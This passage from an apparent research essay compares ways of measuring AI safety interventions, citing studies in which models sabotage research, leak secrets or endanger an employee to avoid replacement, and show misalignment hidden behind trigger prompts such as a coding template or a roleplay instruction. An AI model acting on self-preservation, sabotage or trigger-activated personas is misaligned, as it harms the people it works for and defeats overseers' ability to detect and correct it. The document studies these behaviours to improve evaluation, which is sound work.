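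The name of the AI in the scenario also affects the baseline. In variants of the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name, though it still misbehaved often as Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that another name weakens the model's attachment to the character it learned in safety training. The name could plausibly also change which intervention ranks higher. Documents about how Claude behaves might help most when the AI is called Claude, and stories about other AIs might help more under other names. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers about what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, which gives this idea some support. Nobody seems to have tested it directly by running every trained model under both kinds of name.

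### The same two methods on two starting models

Trying both methods on more than one starting model can show whether the result depends on that model. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) did this with two open models. One method fine-tuned the model on conversations that showed good behaviour and step-by-step reasoning. The other first trained it on documents discussing a specification of how it should behave, then fine-tuned it on conversations. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent, learns that it may be replaced, and can leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this.

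| Starting model | Baseline | Conversations only | Documents, then conversations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% | 43 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% | 7 points |

The documents helped both models on average across four training seeds, so the order of the methods looks fairly secure. The size of the advantage looks less secure, because it was large for Qwen2.5-32B and small for Qwen3-32B. The baselines of 68% and 54% are not far enough apart to explain this difference on their own. Qwen3-32B also learned much more from the conversations than Qwen2.5-32B did.

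When Li and colleagues increased the number of training conversations to up to 80,000, both methods brought Qwen3-32B's rate close to zero. They say that the test had become too easy and that harder ones are needed. If they had reported only the largest training runs, the methods would have looked equal.

A toy experiment in the same work shows that two models can share their fine-tuning data and still differ. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. After fine-tuning, the first copy favoured cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second agreed more with pro-American political opinions. A test about cheese would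 probably not have detected this difference.

### Thirteen datasets in two orders

EMERGE's 13 harmful datasets make 78 pairs. Domingues and colleagues found that 21% of these pairs, or about 16, had opposite orders on the eight showcase questions and on EMERGE's own average.

Training on wrong answers about finance produced misaligned replies to the eight questions 18% of the time, slightly more often than training on flattery (17%) and much more often than training on made-up facts (8%). On EMERGE's average, flattery scored 0.33 and made-up facts 0.31, each more than double the score for finance.

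Some of that reversal comes from how EMERGE calculates its average. The flattery and made-up-facts datasets touch on so many subjects that filtering left only five of the eight behaviours to average. One of the missing three is help with weapons of mass destruction, which rose less than any other behaviour. Leaving it out probably raises these two averages relative to the finance average, which includes it.

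The missing baselines on the eight questions matter less here. Every dataset was used to fine-tune the same eight models, so subtracting those baselines would lower all 13 averages equally without changing their order.

Across all 104 fine-tuned models, the rate on the eight questions had a correlation of 0.84 with the EMERGE average, so the questions separate badly damaged models from mildly damaged ones quite well. They are poor at showing what kind of damage a model has. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, and in 68% of those pairs at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. The largest difference was usually in deception. A team that picked a safety method by its score on the eight questions could easily pick one that does nothing to reduce lying. Since each model had only one training run per dataset, some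 models with close scores may also have swapped places by chance.

### Learning from wrong answers

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem with tests of ability. Most of the surprising claims about reinforcement learning came from experiments with Qwen models on maths. Wu and colleagues tested several of these claims on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using maths problems and logic puzzles. One claim was that a model trained only to make its wrong answers less likely can learn almost as much as one trained on both its right and wrong answers.

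| Model and test | Before training | Wrong answers only | Right answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 68.7% | 70.3% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, SynLogic puzzles | 1.5% | 1.5% | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 36.9% | 35.7% | 38.6% |
| Llama, SynLogic puzzles | 0.8% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 21.0% |

On maths, the choice of training answers makes little difference. Llama does slightly better when trained only on wrong answers, by six problems out of 500. On the logic puzzles, training on wrong answers improves neither model. This makes sense if learning from mistakes mostly shifts a model towards right answers it already gives fairly often, because a model that solves 1.5% of the puzzles has few such answers.

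Wu and colleagues argue that the odd methods work when the model is already good at the task, as measured by the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct. The ordinary baseline score, based on one attempt, is a poorer guide. After training with random rewards, Qwen's score fell from 45.2% to 32.7% on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, but rose from 27.2% to 53.6% on the Operation problems of another benchmark, KOR-Bench. The rule has exceptions, since random rewards also raised Qwen's score on the SynLogic puzzles from 1.5% to 10.2%.

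The table's 40.8% baseline for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 looks too low, since Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6%. The model scored 57.5% after training with random rewards, which would be a large gain over 40.8% but no gain over 64.6%. The ranking of the rewards doesn't depend on the baseline. Correct rewards gave 71.0% from the same starting model in the same setup, so the difference between the two rewards is the same whichever baseline is used. A low baseline can therefore undermine the claim that a method works without affecting the claim that another method works better.

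### Fixes that fail when the prompt changes

Two safety fixes can also score the same on a standard test but very differently when the prompt changes. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examined three ways to prevent or repair emergent misalignment. The simplest is to mix harmless conversations into the harmful training data. Another is to train the model on harmless conversations afterwards. The researchers tested both on GPT-4o, with insecure code as the harmful data, using the eight showcase questions. They then repeated the questions with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a piece of Python text.

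| GPT-4o | No system prompt | Coding system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless conversations | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 harmless conversations | Near 0% | 0.41% |

The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the coding prompt, so the prompt didn't cause them by itself. All three versions look equally safe on the standard test, which omits the prompt, but with the prompt, training on harmless data afterwards looks more than 50 times better than mixing it in. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the amount of harmless data differed as well as its timing.

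The cue can also be an everyday topic. The researchers trained another GPT-4o model on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The third fix, inoculation prompting, produced a complete reversal. It adds to the training examples an instruction that accounts for the unwanted behaviour, in the hope that the model will drop the behaviour when the instruction is absent. Dubiński and colleagues mixed 90 examples whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, with 3,000 harmless ones. The 90 questions all asked for a distinctive answer format. They trained some copies of GPT-4.1 on the unmodified data and ten copies on the data with the system prompt "When roleplaying,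 adopt an unexpected character". Then they asked each copy its name, requesting the same format.

| System prompt during the test | Says it is Hitler, ordinary training | Says it is Hitler, inoculated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 0% to 1% in seven of ten copies |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | 0% to 90%, depending on the copy |
| The instruction from training | 0% | Nearly 100% |

Without a system prompt, inoculation is a great success. With the training instruction, it is a disaster, and the ordinary training that it was meant to improve on gives a perfect score. (The researchers also left out of the analysis one inoculated copy in which the fix had failed even without a system prompt. A developer who trains only once has to reckon with that risk.)

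We can use the same arithmetic as for X and Y to work out which matters more. If an inoculated model misbehaves only when the instruction is present, it has the lower overall rate as long as the instruction appears in fewer than about 24% of prompts. Ordinary users would almost never type that instruction, so inoculation seems better on average. But the average is misleading if someone is looking for the trigger. Triggers are also hard to list in advance, since even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

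These results and those from Anthropic are reasons to add different kinds of prompts to a test set. Prompts unlike the safety training examples can show that a fix works only in situations similar to those examples. Prompts that resemble the harmful training data can reveal behaviour that a fix has hidden. The second kind is harder to write because a developer often doesn't know that the training data contains anything harmful.

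### Giving every model the same practice

Researchers sometimes want to compare models that began from different starting points but can't rerun both interventions on each one. For these cases, researchers who study tests of ability have proposed giving all the models the same training on the task before testing them.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 pretrained models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. With the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on the GSM8K maths problems. They then fine-tuned every model on the same large collection of similar questions, none of them from the tests. Both gaps shrank to about half a point, and the average model moved 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking. The newer models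 had apparently seen more material like the tests, which is legitimate but makes the original scores weak evidence of which models are more capable.

Equal practice also makes different tests agree more. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With equal practice, average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that, ignoring ties, the share of pairs in opposite orders fell from 24% to 12%. The 21% disagreement in EMERGE is therefore about the same as that between two ordinary benchmarks of ability.

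The proposal needs training data for every test, more computing, and access to the weights or a fine-tuning service. Practising before a maths test shows how well a model can do maths, which is often what a buyer wants to know. The method has a more serious problem with behaviour, because practising before an honesty test shows how easily a model learns to pass it. The untreated model might then pass too, which would remove the difference the researcher wanted to measure. Anthropic's honeypot training is a reason for caution, because it lowered the measured rate without a matching improvement elsewhere.

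A limited version, in which models practise only the *format* of a test on harmless questions, may still be useful because it keeps confusion about the format from counting as misbehaviour. All four of Tice and colleagues' models practised this way with multiple-choice questions. Even harmless training can weaken a model's safety, so researchers need to measure the behaviour before and after the practice. The full version can also test whether an intervention lasts. If X still beats Y after both models have had identical further training, that is a good sign for X, but it doesn't replace comparing the models that people will actually use.

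### A procedure for comparing interventions

1. Start both interventions from the same saved model and match the amount of training. Keep an untreated copy as the reference model. If the claim is about models in general, repeat the whole comparison on a second starting model, as Li and colleagues did.
2. Choose several test sets before training anything. Include one close to the safety training data, one that resembles the harmful data if there is any, and at least one far from both. Tice and colleagues' article-sourced and textbook-sourced questions were a near and a less near set, and Korbak and colleagues' agentic tests were further away.
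3. Run the reference model on every set, and add a harder set if its rate is close to zero.
4. Write down which result will decide the ranking. This may be the rate on one set, or an average with weights that reflect real use. If it is an average, name the measure too.
5. Train each intervention with several seeds and test all the models on the same prompts, under the same names and system prompts.
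6. Calculate the difference between X and Y directly on each set, with its interval, instead of checking which of them differs significantly from the reference model.
7. Publish every rate. If the order changes between two sets and both intervals exclude zero, say which prompts favour which intervention, and how common those prompts would have to be for the choice to change.
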